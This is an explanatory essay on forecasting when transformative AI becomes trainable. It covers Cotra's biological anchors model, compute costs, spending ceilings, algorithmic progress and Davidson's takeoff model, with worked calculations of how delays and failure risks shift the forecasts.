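# Cost, feasibility and organisational limits on training transformative AI in timeline forecasts

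## What lies between affordable compute and a finished training run

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI whose effect on the world would be at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Forecasters have few precedents for its arrival, and many of them address the narrower question of when somebody will be able to pay for the computation needed to train it. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, did this in her 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", which estimates the computation needed from comparisons with brains and evolution. She asked in which year the required amount might "become attainable for an AI development project". Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, quotes this wording in its 2022 guide to her report.

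The affordability date is the first year in which a project is willing to spend enough to cover that bill. The model still has to be built after that. The question is how much time and risk of failure this adds, and whether a forecast that stops at the affordability date is wrong by enough to matter.

### Training runs and FLOP

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets their values. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gives the example of a network that has to tell dogs from cats. Engineers feed in a million labelled photographs, and each one leads to a small adjustment that makes the right answer more likely on similar pictures. Language models learn from text in much the same way, by predicting the next word. They also learn by trial and error in training environments, which are tasks or simulated settings with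 some way of scoring success. A training run is one continuous process of this kind. Experiments and failed attempts come before the final training run, which produces the model that people use.

Training a model consists of arithmetic operations, each called a FLOP. (FLOP/s means operations per second, a measure of speed.) The size of a training run is usually measured by its total FLOP, and "compute" means computation used or available. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's report. Google's PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶, the largest run then known.

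Forecasters focus on compute for several reasons. Epoch AI notes in the guide that many of the methods behind today's systems had existed for decades, but became competitive only when researchers had the compute to run them at scale. Scaling laws, fitted curves that relate performance to the scale of training, suggest that more compute brings regular gains. Compute is also easy to count, unlike data quality and good ideas. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still describes progress as "dominated by scale" and reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

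The guide's comparison of compute growth with algorithmic progress (the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance) has aged less well. In 2022 it compared a ten-billion-fold growth in compute since 2010 with a 44-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2012, a figure that came from image classifiers. Recent estimates for language models are far higher. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that nearly agree. Epoch AI estimates that the required compute halves about every eight months; Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guesses at a fourfold gain a year; and Gundlach and colleagues, in *The Price of Progress* (2025), find about threefold. The agreement is a bit less impressive than it looks, since Gundlach and colleagues started from the price of running models, not of training them. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a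 year and compute fivefold, better algorithms supply about two-fifths of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

Algorithmic progress is hard to separate from compute, so it isn't a good reason to watch compute less closely. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature survey, with some small tests, by a University of Chicago team. The team found that the largest algorithmic advances historically took a lot of compute to develop and validate.

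### From dollars to compute

Money becomes compute by one multiplication. With the budget and the price that Cotra chose in 2020 for the year 2025:

1 billion dollars × 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar = 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A billion dollars buys about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a little less than the compute used to train Grok 4. Algorithmic progress is a further factor. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute in the usual way, as training compute multiplied by the gain in compute efficiency since a base year. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the same billion dollars buys 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute after one year and 3.6 × 10²⁷ after two, with no extra chips. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, another forecast of TAI, similarly combines investment and hardware prices into "physical FLOP" and then adjusts the result by an algorithmic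 factor. Epoch AI acknowledges that this is a simplification, because it assumes that an improvement saves the same multiple of compute in a small run as in an enormous one.

The FLOP-per-dollar figure reflects engineering skill as well as price. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares Cotra's inputs with those of a forecasting tournament, gives the reasons Cotra raised her figure to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2022. Her reference chip had a successor two to three times as powerful. She had used public rental prices, and big companies pay two to three times less. She had also assumed that a run gets a third of its chips' rated speed, when practice had moved to about a half. Taken at their midpoints, these corrections multiply to a little over nine (2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5), which is almost the whole revision. The last correction is to utilisation, the share of rated speed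 that a run gets, which depends on people who can keep thousands of chips busy, even though the figure that includes it looks like a market rate.

A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* used hardware figures to estimate the training compute of Mythos, a 2026 model from Anthropic. The estimate assumes 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each rated at 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in low-precision arithmetic, running for three months at 40% of that speed, which gives about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This is an outsider's guess, but the method is sound, and it shows that time and utilisation matter as much as the number of chips.

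It also shows why "the cost of a run" is ambiguous. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* gives a price of 26,000 dollars for an H100 in 2025, so those chips cost 5.2 billion dollars. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a median of about 3.9 years after release for how long leading chips stay in use for frontier training, so a three-month run uses up about 330 million dollars of the chips' value. The amortised cost of the run is that amount plus a similar share of the cost of the buildings. But whoever wants to train still needs to buy or rent the full 5.2 billion dollars' worth of hardware.

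### What still has to happen

Suppose the multiplication comes out large enough. In Cotra's framework, as Karnofsky explains it, TAI would then probably follow. He goes on to point out that training also takes researchers, experiments and a workable set-up for trial and error. Spelled out a little further, these things have to happen:

1. Someone decides to pay. Being able to afford a run is different from preferring it to every other use of the money. Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, but that is the bill for a whole company, and a single run has to compete for its share.
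2. The buyer obtains chips and power. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, and three companies make most of the fast memory that goes into them. Leaders of most major AI companies say they want more chips than they can get, Epoch AI reports, and chips without a grid connection just sit in warehouses. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.
3. The software runs at that scale. Real speed depends on the network between the chips, on memory bandwidth and on how well the code suits the hardware, so a specification sheet settles little.
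4. Data and training environments exist. Karnofsky thinks this may be the most important item, because the model needs a huge number of tries at the task that matters, and arranging them could turn out to be prohibitively difficult. A million tries at labelling a photograph are cheap. A million tries at writing a scientific paper are not.
5. Experiments find a recipe, meaning a design, a mix of data and a set of training choices that work at full size. If the Chicago team is right about the largest advances, small cheap tests will not always reveal it.
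6. Staff carry it out. They have to notice when something is going wrong, repair it, and judge whether the run is worth continuing.
7. The organisation lets the run finish. Managers may want the chips for something else, or may worry about what they are training. Governments may step in too: a commenter on *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* expects people to try to regulate AI and thinks this could delay it.

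Much of the work for a training run can begin before the compute is affordable. Experiments can start years before the final run, and a company that expects to be able to afford the compute can order its data centre two years ahead. Only work that is still unfinished when the company has enough money can delay the run. Calling compute the bottleneck is therefore an empirical claim that everything else will be ready sooner. For physical inputs, this claim has some support from a study commissioned by Google DeepMind and summarised in Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025*. The study extrapolated compute, power and training data to 2030 and concluded that each potential bottleneck it examined was likely to be surmountable. Trends in power supply are little help in predicting a shortage of skilled staff or of managers willing to continue.

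### Left out, folded in or modelled

A forecaster can omit an item on this list, fold it into another number, or model it as a separate quantity that readers can dispute and change. Cotra's report models willingness to spend separately, with a starting value, a growth rate and a ceiling. Neither she nor the forecaster Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023, modelled the length of training runs. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls this omission a reasonable simplification at the time. Cotra acknowledged that her model also leaves out regulation, and argued that unforeseen bottlenecks of that kind make it overstate the chance of TAI in the near term.

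A limit is harder to spot when a forecast folds it into another quantity, as when FLOP per dollar already includes utilisation. Algorithmic progress, as Epoch AI's *AI software progress* uses the term, also covers better data and training techniques, so projecting it forward assumes that researchers will keep finding improvements in these too. In Hadshar's account, Cotra estimated that a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a transformative project by 2040, and that a whole project might cost two to ten times as much as the compute for its final run, which left about 100 billion dollars for that run. Her forecast therefore already includes the cost of salaries, experiments and failed attempts, but not the months they take. Adding the cost of failed experiments to her estimate would count it twice, though there may be a case for adding a year to her date to allow for them.

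### Delay and prevention

Some barriers delay success and others prevent it, and the two affect a forecast differently. If F(t) is the probability that the compute is affordable by year t, and the remaining steps always succeed but take d years, the probability of TAI by year t is F(t − d), which shifts the curve d years later without changing its height. If the steps take no time but succeed only with probability q, the result is q × F(t), which is lower at every date by a factor of q. With both the delay and the chance of failure, it is q × F(t − d).

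Cotra's 2020 figures, as Epoch AI gives them, were about 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. A 20-year delay, which is a very long one, would move the 47% to 2070. Now suppose instead a one-in-five chance that nobody ever manages to build the necessary training environments. The figure for 2050 drops to about 38% and the one for 2100 to about 62%, and waiting does not bring the difference back. (Some other route to TAI might, but then the forecast is no longer about this one.)

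A barrier that more compute can overcome only delays a training run, usually by less than people expect. Suppose poor utilisation and a failed first attempt together raise the compute needed tenfold. Cotra assumed that spending would double every two years, the price of compute would halve every two and a half, and the compute that algorithms need would halve every two to three. At those rates, the effective compute available to a run grows about 2.5-fold a year, so the tenfold increase causes a delay of roughly two and a half years. At the faster rates above, fivefold a year for training compute and threefold for algorithms, the delay is about ten months. These estimates hold only while growth continues at the assumed rates, and the method does not apply to barriers that more chips cannot remove, such as a missing training environment.

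A barrier's effect on a timeline forecast also depends on whether it affects one company or all of them. If four laboratories each had a 30% chance of ruining a run (an invented figure), and their failures were independent, the chance that all four would fail is less than 1%. A high risk of failure at individual firms may therefore have little effect on a forecast of the first TAI anywhere. A memory shortage or a gap in what anyone knows how to train could have a larger effect, because it would affect all four laboratories at once.

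The evidence is patchy. For the few companies whose figures are available, cost accounts show how a budget divides between the final run and the work before it. Forecasts from the early 2020s are now old enough to compare with what firms later spent. Engineers can calculate how large a run the hardware could support and partly check the result against records of real runs. The most direct evidence on the organisational steps is the laboratories' own delays, disappointments and pauses up to late 2026, but it is also the hardest to interpret. A company that drops a run seldom explains whether it lacked the money, the technical knowledge or the wish to continue, and an unannounced run can fail without any outsider learning of it.

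## How the biological anchors model decides when training is affordable

For each year up to 2100, Cotra's model compares the compute a project could buy with the compute training would require. She defines transformative AI (TAI) as AI that makes economic growth about ten times faster. In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, she said the economy would double in about two and a half years, compared with about 25 now. To estimate a training cost, she narrows this to a "transformative model", a single trained network that would have this effect if many copies of it were at work.

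### What the training would take

The estimate starts from the computing speed of the human brain, which Cotra puts at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s based on a colleague's study. She guesses that a transformative model would need ten times as much. The model could be somewhat less capable than a person, which lowers the requirement by perhaps a factor of ten, but human-designed systems tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude less efficient than evolved ones.

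That is the cost of running the model. For the cost of training it, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, uses a formula with three factors:

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the model's computation per "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much data as a person does in one second. H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, meaning how much experience the model must process before it is clear whether a change to it helped or hurt. The part in brackets is the number of such stretches of experience that training takes. It grows with the number of parameters, P, at a rate that Cotra estimates from theory and from scaling laws. Her central values are 10¹⁶ for F and 3 × 10¹⁴ for P. Suppose, as a simplification, that training takes one stretch per parameter and that each lasts 30 subjective seconds:

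10¹⁶ × 30 × 3 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 10³² FLOP

With stretches of one subjective year the result is about 10³⁸. Cotra calls H her biggest source of uncertainty.

The model uses six "anchors", each a hypothesis about which biological quantity is the right comparison. The medians and weights are from Epoch AI's guide.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
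| Neural network (short, medium and long horizon) | Speed of the brain, with as many parameters as current designs would have at that speed | 10³², 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁷ | 65% together, of which 30% for medium |
| Genome | Speed of the brain, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that all six are much too low. Cotra told Filan that her answer spans about 22 orders of magnitude, so a twofold or even tenfold difference in budget is small by comparison.

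### Price and algorithms

Cotra assumes that a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, and that this amount doubles every two and a half years until it has risen by about six orders of magnitude. She guessed the six from past progress. She told Filan that hardware had improved by twelve orders of magnitude in 75 years, and she supposed that it would improve by half as many in the next 80.

Cotra gave engineering reasons for her near-term price forecast, which Hadshar quotes from the report. Moving data accounted for 70 to 80% of the cost of a chip, and designs with more local memory might cut total costs by a factor of three. Arithmetic at half the precision might save another factor of two. Together these would give a sixfold gain within five to ten years. Part of that gain depends on whether the people doing the training can get a model to learn with low-precision arithmetic. Cotra trusted the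 price forecast to about 2040, but thought it was the part of her report most likely to contain mistakes that an expert could point out.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress on two sources, an OpenAI study of image classifiers and an older survey of six domains by the researcher Katja Grace. According to Hadshar, the first implies that the compute needed for a fixed result halves every 13 to 16 months, and the second implies every 13 to 36 months. Cotra assumed slower progress, with compute halving every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. She reasoned that researchers can tune their methods directly against a benchmark, but cannot do the same to reduce the compute needed for a transformative model, because none exists yet. Reducing that compute might also require separate advances in vision, language and motor control. The slower rate therefore makes some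 allowance for the difficulty of research. Cotra also assumed that progress would eventually level off, but said she had "basically nothing to go on" in choosing where.

### The spending curve

The spending curve starts at 1 billion dollars for a single run in 2025. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft, had taken about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which would cost about a million dollars at Cotra's prices. To reach a billion from there, spending would have to double ten times, or once every six months from 2020 to 2025. Cotra thought this was consistent with the recent pace and with what a company like Google could pay. She also guessed that some company had already trained an unpublished model with two to eight times the compute of AlphaStar.

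Her dates are for the first completion of a run of a given size, which may come well before anyone publishes it. The starting point therefore already includes the ordinary time needed to prepare and carry out a run, provided that larger runs take no longer.

For 2025 to 2040, Cotra bases her spending forecast on how much a large firm could raise. She supposes that a company has already paid for a billion-dollar training run and sees a chance of training a transformative model, then asks how much more it could spend. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion. The market value of such firms was about ten times their cash, or close to a trillion dollars. A firm might borrow 10 to 50% of its market value for such a project, adding $100 to $500 billion. Cotra also expected these firms to grow as a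 share of the economy if AI kept improving. She therefore estimates that a firm could spend "hundreds of billions" of dollars on a whole project by 2040.

If the whole project costs 2 to 10 times as much as the compute for its final run, dividing the total cost by that ratio gives Cotra's figure of about 100 billion dollars for the run. As quoted by Hadshar, Cotra thought that total costs "could get to within" this range in the medium term. That wording suggests that she thought the ratio was higher in 2020 and expected spending on the final run to grow faster than spending on the rest of the project.

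The inputs allow a wide range of training budgets. A firm with $50 billion in cash that can borrow $100 billion, and that spends ten dollars on the whole project for every dollar of final compute, has $15 billion for the run. A firm with $100 billion in cash that can borrow $500 billion, and that spends two dollars per dollar of final compute, has $300 billion. If effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, this twentyfold difference shifts the date when training becomes affordable by only a little over three years.

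Cotra based the price of compute on rental rates, so the $100 billion covers the use of chips, not their purchase. A three-month run uses up only about a fifteenth of the chips' working life, so the owner of the chips behind a $100 billion run would have roughly a trillion dollars tied up in them, or less if the run is longer or if much of the rent goes to power and profit. The training company need not own the chips, but someone must, and an argument based on one firm's cash and credit doesn't show that anyone would buy them.

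### Why the doubling time is 2 in some sources and 2.5 in others

Increasing spending from $1 billion to $100 billion over 15 years takes 6.6 doublings, or one every 2.26 years. The text of Cotra's report rounds this to about two years, and Epoch AI's guide repeats that figure. But Hadshar lists Cotra's input as 2.5 years, and Cotra used 2.5 herself when she read numbers off her spreadsheet for Filan.

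Hadshar explains that the two-year doubling time applies from 2025 to 2040, after which it lengthens as spending nears its ceiling. A single figure for the whole period from 2025 would be slightly higher. A training run in 2040 would cost $181 billion if spending doubled every two years and $64 billion if it doubled every two and a half, on either side of the $100 billion that Cotra was aiming for. The gap between the two estimates equals only a bit more than a year of growth in effective compute.

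### The ceiling of 1% of GDP

Cotra caps spending on a single training run at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, which she assumes will grow by 3% a year. She based the cap on two American megaprojects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of a year's GDP over five years, or about 0.3% a year, and the Apollo programme cost about 3.6% over its four peak years, or about 0.9% a year. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* gives similar peaks, 0.4% for the Manhattan Project and about 0.8% for NASA in the Apollo years, so Cotra's 1% is slightly above both.

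These precedents are whole programmes, however, while the ceiling covers only the compute for one run. If a project costs 2 to 10 times as much as its final run, a project whose final run reached the ceiling would cost 2 to 10% of GDP, well beyond Apollo unless the work is spread over many years. If the ceiling applied to the whole project instead, the final run could cost at most 0.1 to 0.5% of GDP. Using the American GDP that Epoch AI's figures imply, that is currently 30 to 150 billion dollars, compared with about 300 billion under Cotra's rule.

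Cotra's spending curve ends up at nearly a trillion dollars for a training run. She had heard from some people that this was impossible to believe, and from others that it was far less than it would be rational to pay for TAI. Filan commented that spending could hardly rise by more than another two orders of magnitude anyway, which is small compared with the uncertainty about how much compute is required. Cotra read off a date of about 2035 for reaching the ceiling if spending doubles every year, about 2050 if it doubles every 2.5 years, and 2070 if it doubles every three years. Plain exponential growth from a billion dollars gives roughly 2034, 2048 and 2053, so the 2070 date fits only if the spreadsheet's curve flattens well before it reaches the ceiling.

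### The year 2035 worked through

Cotra published a spreadsheet with the report that combines the pieces. The table follows the spreadsheet's method but leaves out the gradual flattening of the spending curve. It assumes that spending doubles every two years, the price of compute halves every two and a half years, and better algorithms halve the compute needed every two and a half years, a middle value. The last column gives the result in FLOP with 2020 algorithms, so that it can be compared with the anchors.

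| Year | Spending on one run | FLOP per dollar | Physical FLOP | Gain from algorithms since 2025 | Effective FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1 | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10²⁷ | 4 | 3.6 × 10²⁸ |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 16 | 3.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 2040 | $181 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 4.6 × 10³⁰ | 64 | 3 × 10³² |

By 2035, ten years after the start, spending has doubled five times to $32 billion, and FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency have each doubled four times. Multiplying the three gives 3.3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. This is about 300 times the median of the lifetime anchor, but about a thirtieth of the median for the short-horizon network and a ten-thousandth of the median for the medium-horizon network.

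To turn this into a probability, the model multiplies each anchor's chance of needing no more than 3.3 × 10³⁰ FLOP by the anchor's weight, then adds up the results. Cotra's estimate for 2036 was about 20%. The lifetime anchor can contribute at most 5 percentage points of that. The other 15 or so come from the lower tails of anchors whose central estimates are still above that FLOP limit, so the early probabilities depend heavily on how wide she made the distributions.

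The middle of the forecast is easier to follow. Continuing the table, a project can afford the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ in about 2045, or two years later if spending doubles every 2.5 years. By then the model has covered nearly half of its total weight. The flattening of the spending curve pushes the date back a little further, and Cotra told Filan that the model's median was 2053, which she rounded to 2050. (She moved her median to 2040 in 2022, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* no longer finds a date in the 2050s plausible, though it credits many of her assumptions.)

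### Willingness that depends on belief

Filan asked Cotra how anyone can forecast spending separately when what people will pay depends on what they expect to get. Cotra answered that the spending curve describes what firms would spend if they believed they had "a good shot at some crazy AI system", without being sure of it. She said that the report left this somewhat ambiguous and that she would clarify it in a fuller version.

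The argument can be circular, because the model uses willingness to spend to work out when TAI is affordable, but that willingness already depends on people thinking TAI is within reach. Nobody knows which anchor is right, and the model applies the same spending curve to all of them. If the long-horizon anchor is correct, a $32 billion run in 2035 falls short by a factor of about three million, and so does every run of similar size. The model still assumes that firms will spend $64 billion two years later, despite those failures.

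Investors might fund such large training runs if models that fall short of TAI are profitable, and Cotra thought they could be. She guessed in the report that short-horizon networks could automate, or make much more efficient, more than 5% of economically valuable labour, such as customer service and routine coding. With that much revenue, investors wouldn't need to believe in TAI. But the spending curve should then depend on revenue, which the model doesn't include. Cotra told Filan that if she did it again, she would start with the money the industry returns to investors, the share of profit a firm could keep, its credit limits, and how much doubt would remain among people deciding whether to spend a trillion dollars. She expected them to be rather risk-averse with such sums.

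Based on the table above, if spending stayed at 1 billion dollars forever and the other trends continued, effective compute would reach the 2035 level in 2041, and the medium-horizon median would move from about 2045 to about 2058. So if the belief never forms, the cheaper anchors become affordable about six years late and the middle ones more than a decade late. These delays are large, but they don't put TAI out of reach, because cheaper chips and better algorithms supply more than half of the growth in effective compute.

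People can also believe more than the evidence supports, and a forecast can contribute to this. Cotra's report remained a draft partly because some people she respected worried that a polished version would spread among technology companies and encourage investment in more capable AI. She did not feel strongly about this herself. If they were right, though, the forecast was a small cause of the spending it tried to predict.

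### The adjustment against very cheap anchors

Cotra gives the lifetime anchor only 5%, partly because existing models always need more experience than people do to learn a task, and partly because somebody would very probably have trained a transformative model already if it cost only a million dollars. At 30 billion dollars she is indifferent, since it would be no surprise that nobody had tried. Between these two costs, she reduces the prior probability linearly in the logarithm of cost. If this means multiplying by a weight that rises from zero to one, a training cost of a billion dollars keeps about two-thirds of its prior probability.

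Cotra calls this a rough efficient-markets intuition that nobody passes up that much money for long. People who expected TAI within about five years objected that she assumed markets are more efficient than they are, and that she had ruled out their view in advance. She conceded that she had partly ruled it out. Filan raised the possibility that people would hold back because they thought TAI was dangerous, but Cotra didn't expect the relevant companies to be so altruistic.

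The adjustment relies on the same assumption that critics find in the rest of the forecast, that organisations with enough money will be willing and able to train TAI, but here the assumption makes the forecast later rather than earlier. The absence of TAI in 2020 is good evidence that training costs more than the cheap anchors imply only if somebody with the money would have wanted to do it and known how. If capable organisations often fail to try, or try and fail, that absence is weaker evidence about the cost, so the cheap anchors deserve more weight and TAI may already be affordable or nearly so. A critic who thinks Cotra overrates what organisations can do should therefore move the affordability date earlier as well as add a delay after it.

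The two corrections could be similar in size. Cotra told Filan that her forecast would have been at least five years earlier, and perhaps ten, if she had not used efficient-market reasoning and had expected TAI to arrive suddenly. Part of that difference comes from a related argument that if training TAI were so cheap, weaker systems would already have been earning much more money.

### How far the assumptions move the forecast

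During the interview Cotra changed inputs in the spreadsheet and read out the results.

| Change | Effect on the probability of TAI |
|---|---|
| Spending starts at $100 billion instead of $1 billion | Within five years: from 3% to 10% |
| Spending doubles every year instead of every 2.5 years | By 2036: from 20% to 25% |
| Ceiling at 10% of GDP instead of 1% | Little change in the first 15 years, higher afterwards |
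| No algorithmic progress | By 2036: from about 20% to 12%; by 2100: down to 60% |
| Chance that no anchor suffices stays at 10% instead of falling to 3% | By 2100: from about 80% to 70% |

Doubling spending every year adds only five percentage points to the 2036 probability because the estimated compute requirement spans 22 orders of magnitude. By 2036, spending under yearly doubling has reached its ceiling of around 400 billion dollars, about twenty times the amount on the slower curve, but this covers only 1.3 of those orders of magnitude. The hundredfold higher starting point covers two and adds seven points, while removing algorithmic progress, which cuts effective compute by a factor of about twenty, subtracts eight. Each factor of ten in effective compute therefore changes the probability by very roughly four to six points in the near term. A failure of execution that made the final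 run ten times as expensive would lower the 2036 probability by about the same amount.

The growth rates matter more over longer periods. Hadshar reran the model with median forecasts from a 2022 tournament, whose participants expected spending on the largest run to double only every 8.4 years and the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years. The probability of affordable TAI by 2050 fell from about 46% to about 20%, and the median moved to around 2090. Spending growth made the biggest difference of the inputs she could compare. Cotra's comparison of 20% with 25% is accurate for 2036 but a poor guide to how much willingness to spend matters for the median.

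### Whether the omissions cancel out

Cotra told Filan that the affordability date might be too early or too late. TAI could come later if the data and training environments are still missing when the money is available, even if researchers know how they would train the model. It could come sooner if, for instance, a collection of specialised models, perhaps combined with conventional programming, transforms the economy before anyone can train a single model that would. She thought the uncertainty from such omissions was considerable but smaller than the uncertainty within the biological anchors model itself.

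The model also leaves out how long a training run takes. Filan pointed out that 10³⁰ FLOP on a machine that performs 10²⁰ FLOP per second would take about 10⁵ days, or almost three centuries. Cotra replied that much of the work can be done in parallel. A model learning from 100 million data points, for example, can often process them in 1,000 steps of 100,000 each. She expected this to work for the anchors that need low or moderate amounts of compute and was unsure about the rest. In the report, she notes that a long-horizon model would have to run thousands of times a second, far faster than a person thinks, or its training would take too long.

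The errors in the two directions could cancel out, but only with numbers that nobody has a reason to expect. The invented one-in-five chance that the environments never exist, used again here, lowers the probability for 2050 from 47% to about 38%. An independent route to TAI with a 15% chance of success by 2050 would restore the 47%. To do the same for the other dates in Epoch AI's guide, that route would need a chance of about 2% by 2030 and 41% by 2100. It would also have to be independent of the first route, and a set of specialised models may not be, because it needs data and training environments too. Whatever blocks the single large model may well block the alternative.

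Cotra herself doesn't claim that the errors cancel at every date. She thinks the model too optimistic about the near term and, Epoch AI reports, too pessimistic about the far term, because by then the field will probably have found other paths. On this account the errors offset each other somewhere in the middle. That fits her remark that she trusted the median most. It is less helpful for the purpose of the report, since Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to know whether TAI within 10 to 20 years was a serious possibility, and at that range her two corrections don't balance. (It is also hard to square with another thing she told Filan, that her own distribution was somewhat wider than the model's. Lower early probabilities and higher late ones make a distribution narrower.)

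Some defenders make weaker claims for the model. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for bounding timelines. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* responds to a critique by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, and objects that he reads the compute estimates too directly as a forecast of when TAI will arrive. Epoch AI's guide calls the single large model a "soft upper bound" because it is an unusually brute-force way to reach TAI and someone may find a better way first.

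Missing inputs could still make an upper bound wrong. Other routes can only bring TAI forward, which leaves the bound intact, but the bound fails if a project has enough compute and still can't complete the training. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* describes a case where the compute estimate itself may be too low. Repeating evolution would require simulating the animals' environments as well as their brains, and the environments might take more computation. Cotra thought this unlikely, but wrote that she was less sure of it. The post accepts her assumption for the lifetime and neural network anchors, where training environments would resemble today's, but doubts it for evolution, the anchor that people most often treat as the outer limit.

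Cotra told Filan that the whole analysis assumes that some amount of compute in her range would be enough for researchers, if they suddenly had it, to work out "within a few years" how to train a transformative model. Her curve doesn't add those years after the date when training becomes affordable, which is harmless only if the research is finished by then. She said that someone who gives this premise a 10% chance will get at most a 10% chance of TAI this century from the model, whatever they assume about money.

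## How later models handle spending, delay and research labour

Cotra's spending curve rises on a fixed schedule, regardless of how much AI has earned. Later models tie spending to the share of human work that AI can do, the welfare of a whole economy, or a company's own plans. Most of them also treat better algorithms as a product of research, which requires people and chips and slows when either runs short. None of them models the failure of a final training run.

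### Davidson's model and the "wake-up"

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, keeps Cotra's premise that some amount of compute would be enough if experts had two to five years to experiment with it and design the training run. He raises the target to AGI (artificial general intelligence), which he defines as AI that could "readily" perform nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. His best guess is that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ FLOP, and that training AI able to do 20% of the tasks, weighted by economic value, would take 10³². His main question is how many years would pass between reaching the two levels.

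Like Cotra, he multiplies spending by FLOP per dollar and by a factor for better software, but his Full Takeoff Model breaks the spending down further:

dollars spent on the run = world spending on compute × share that goes to the run

Davidson separates two limits that Cotra's curve combines. A company can quickly raise its share of the world's chips by outbidding other buyers, but total spending on chips can grow only as fast as the industry can expand. Davidson guesses that the company's share would triple every year until it reaches a cap, though he also gives a continuous growth rate of 72%, which would only double it each year. He expects world spending on chips to double about every three years, based on semiconductor revenue, the time it takes to build a chip factory and the growth of munitions production in wartime.

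In Davidson's model, investment speeds up at "wake-up", when the relevant companies and investors grasp how much AI could be worth. He puts this at when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. Labour and capital for hardware research then grow 17% a year instead of 4%, and labour for software research grows 25% instead of 20%. This removes part of the circularity in Cotra's curve, because spending depends on what AI can already do. But the size of the response is still a guess, and no firm in the model weighs the cost of a run against the expected return.

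In Davidson's model, hardware and software improve as cumulative research spending grows. Davidson estimates from historical data that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research brings about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. For software the figure is 1.25, so software improves by about 31% a year when cumulative research spending grows by 25% a year. Hardware responds slowly to a rise in spending because the new spending is small compared with past spending. If growth in annual spending rises from 5% to 17%, cumulative spending takes about eight years to reach 10% growth. The model adds another lag between designing a better chip and producing it, since manufacturers sometimes have to upgrade or build a factory first.

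Once AI can do some of the research, the people can concentrate on the rest. In the simplest version of the model, automating a fraction x of the tasks multiplies output by a factor between

1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³

Automating half the tasks gives a factor of 2 to 8, depending on how many copies of the AI are working. The factor is capped because the tasks that only humans can do limit overall progress. The full model also reserves some tasks for equipment, which in software research means the compute for experiments, so experiments as well as staff can slow progress.

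Davidson roughly calculates that, with human investment alone, effective compute would grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, slowing to 0.4 once the largest training run's share of chips stops rising. At an average of 0.5, it would take eight years to cover the four orders of magnitude between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do 100%. A more careful simulation with extra bottlenecks gives 12 years, which falls to five when AI can speed up research and the economy. Across 10,000 simulations with varied inputs, the median was about three years, and the median date for full automation was 2043, ten years before Cotra's. Davidson estimates that automation brings this date forward by about six years and faster-growing training budgets by about two.

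The model leaves out data, training environments and any lag between developing an AI and using it. Davidson adjusts for these omissions by judgement. He expects the interval to be about 30% longer in general, partly because of unmodelled tasks such as gathering data, but he also gives more weight to a sudden jump in capabilities. His median stays at three years, while his 90th percentile rises from 12.5 to 20 years. He does not account for developers deliberately slowing down because they fear a catastrophe.

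### Criticism of the wake-up and the missing delays

Davidson calls his assumptions about investment "hacky". He has acknowledged that AI firms might fail to capture the value they create, and might then be unable to raise money for training runs much above $5 billion, even after the wake-up. The simulation leaves out this possibility, because its investment accelerates whether or not anyone has made a profit.

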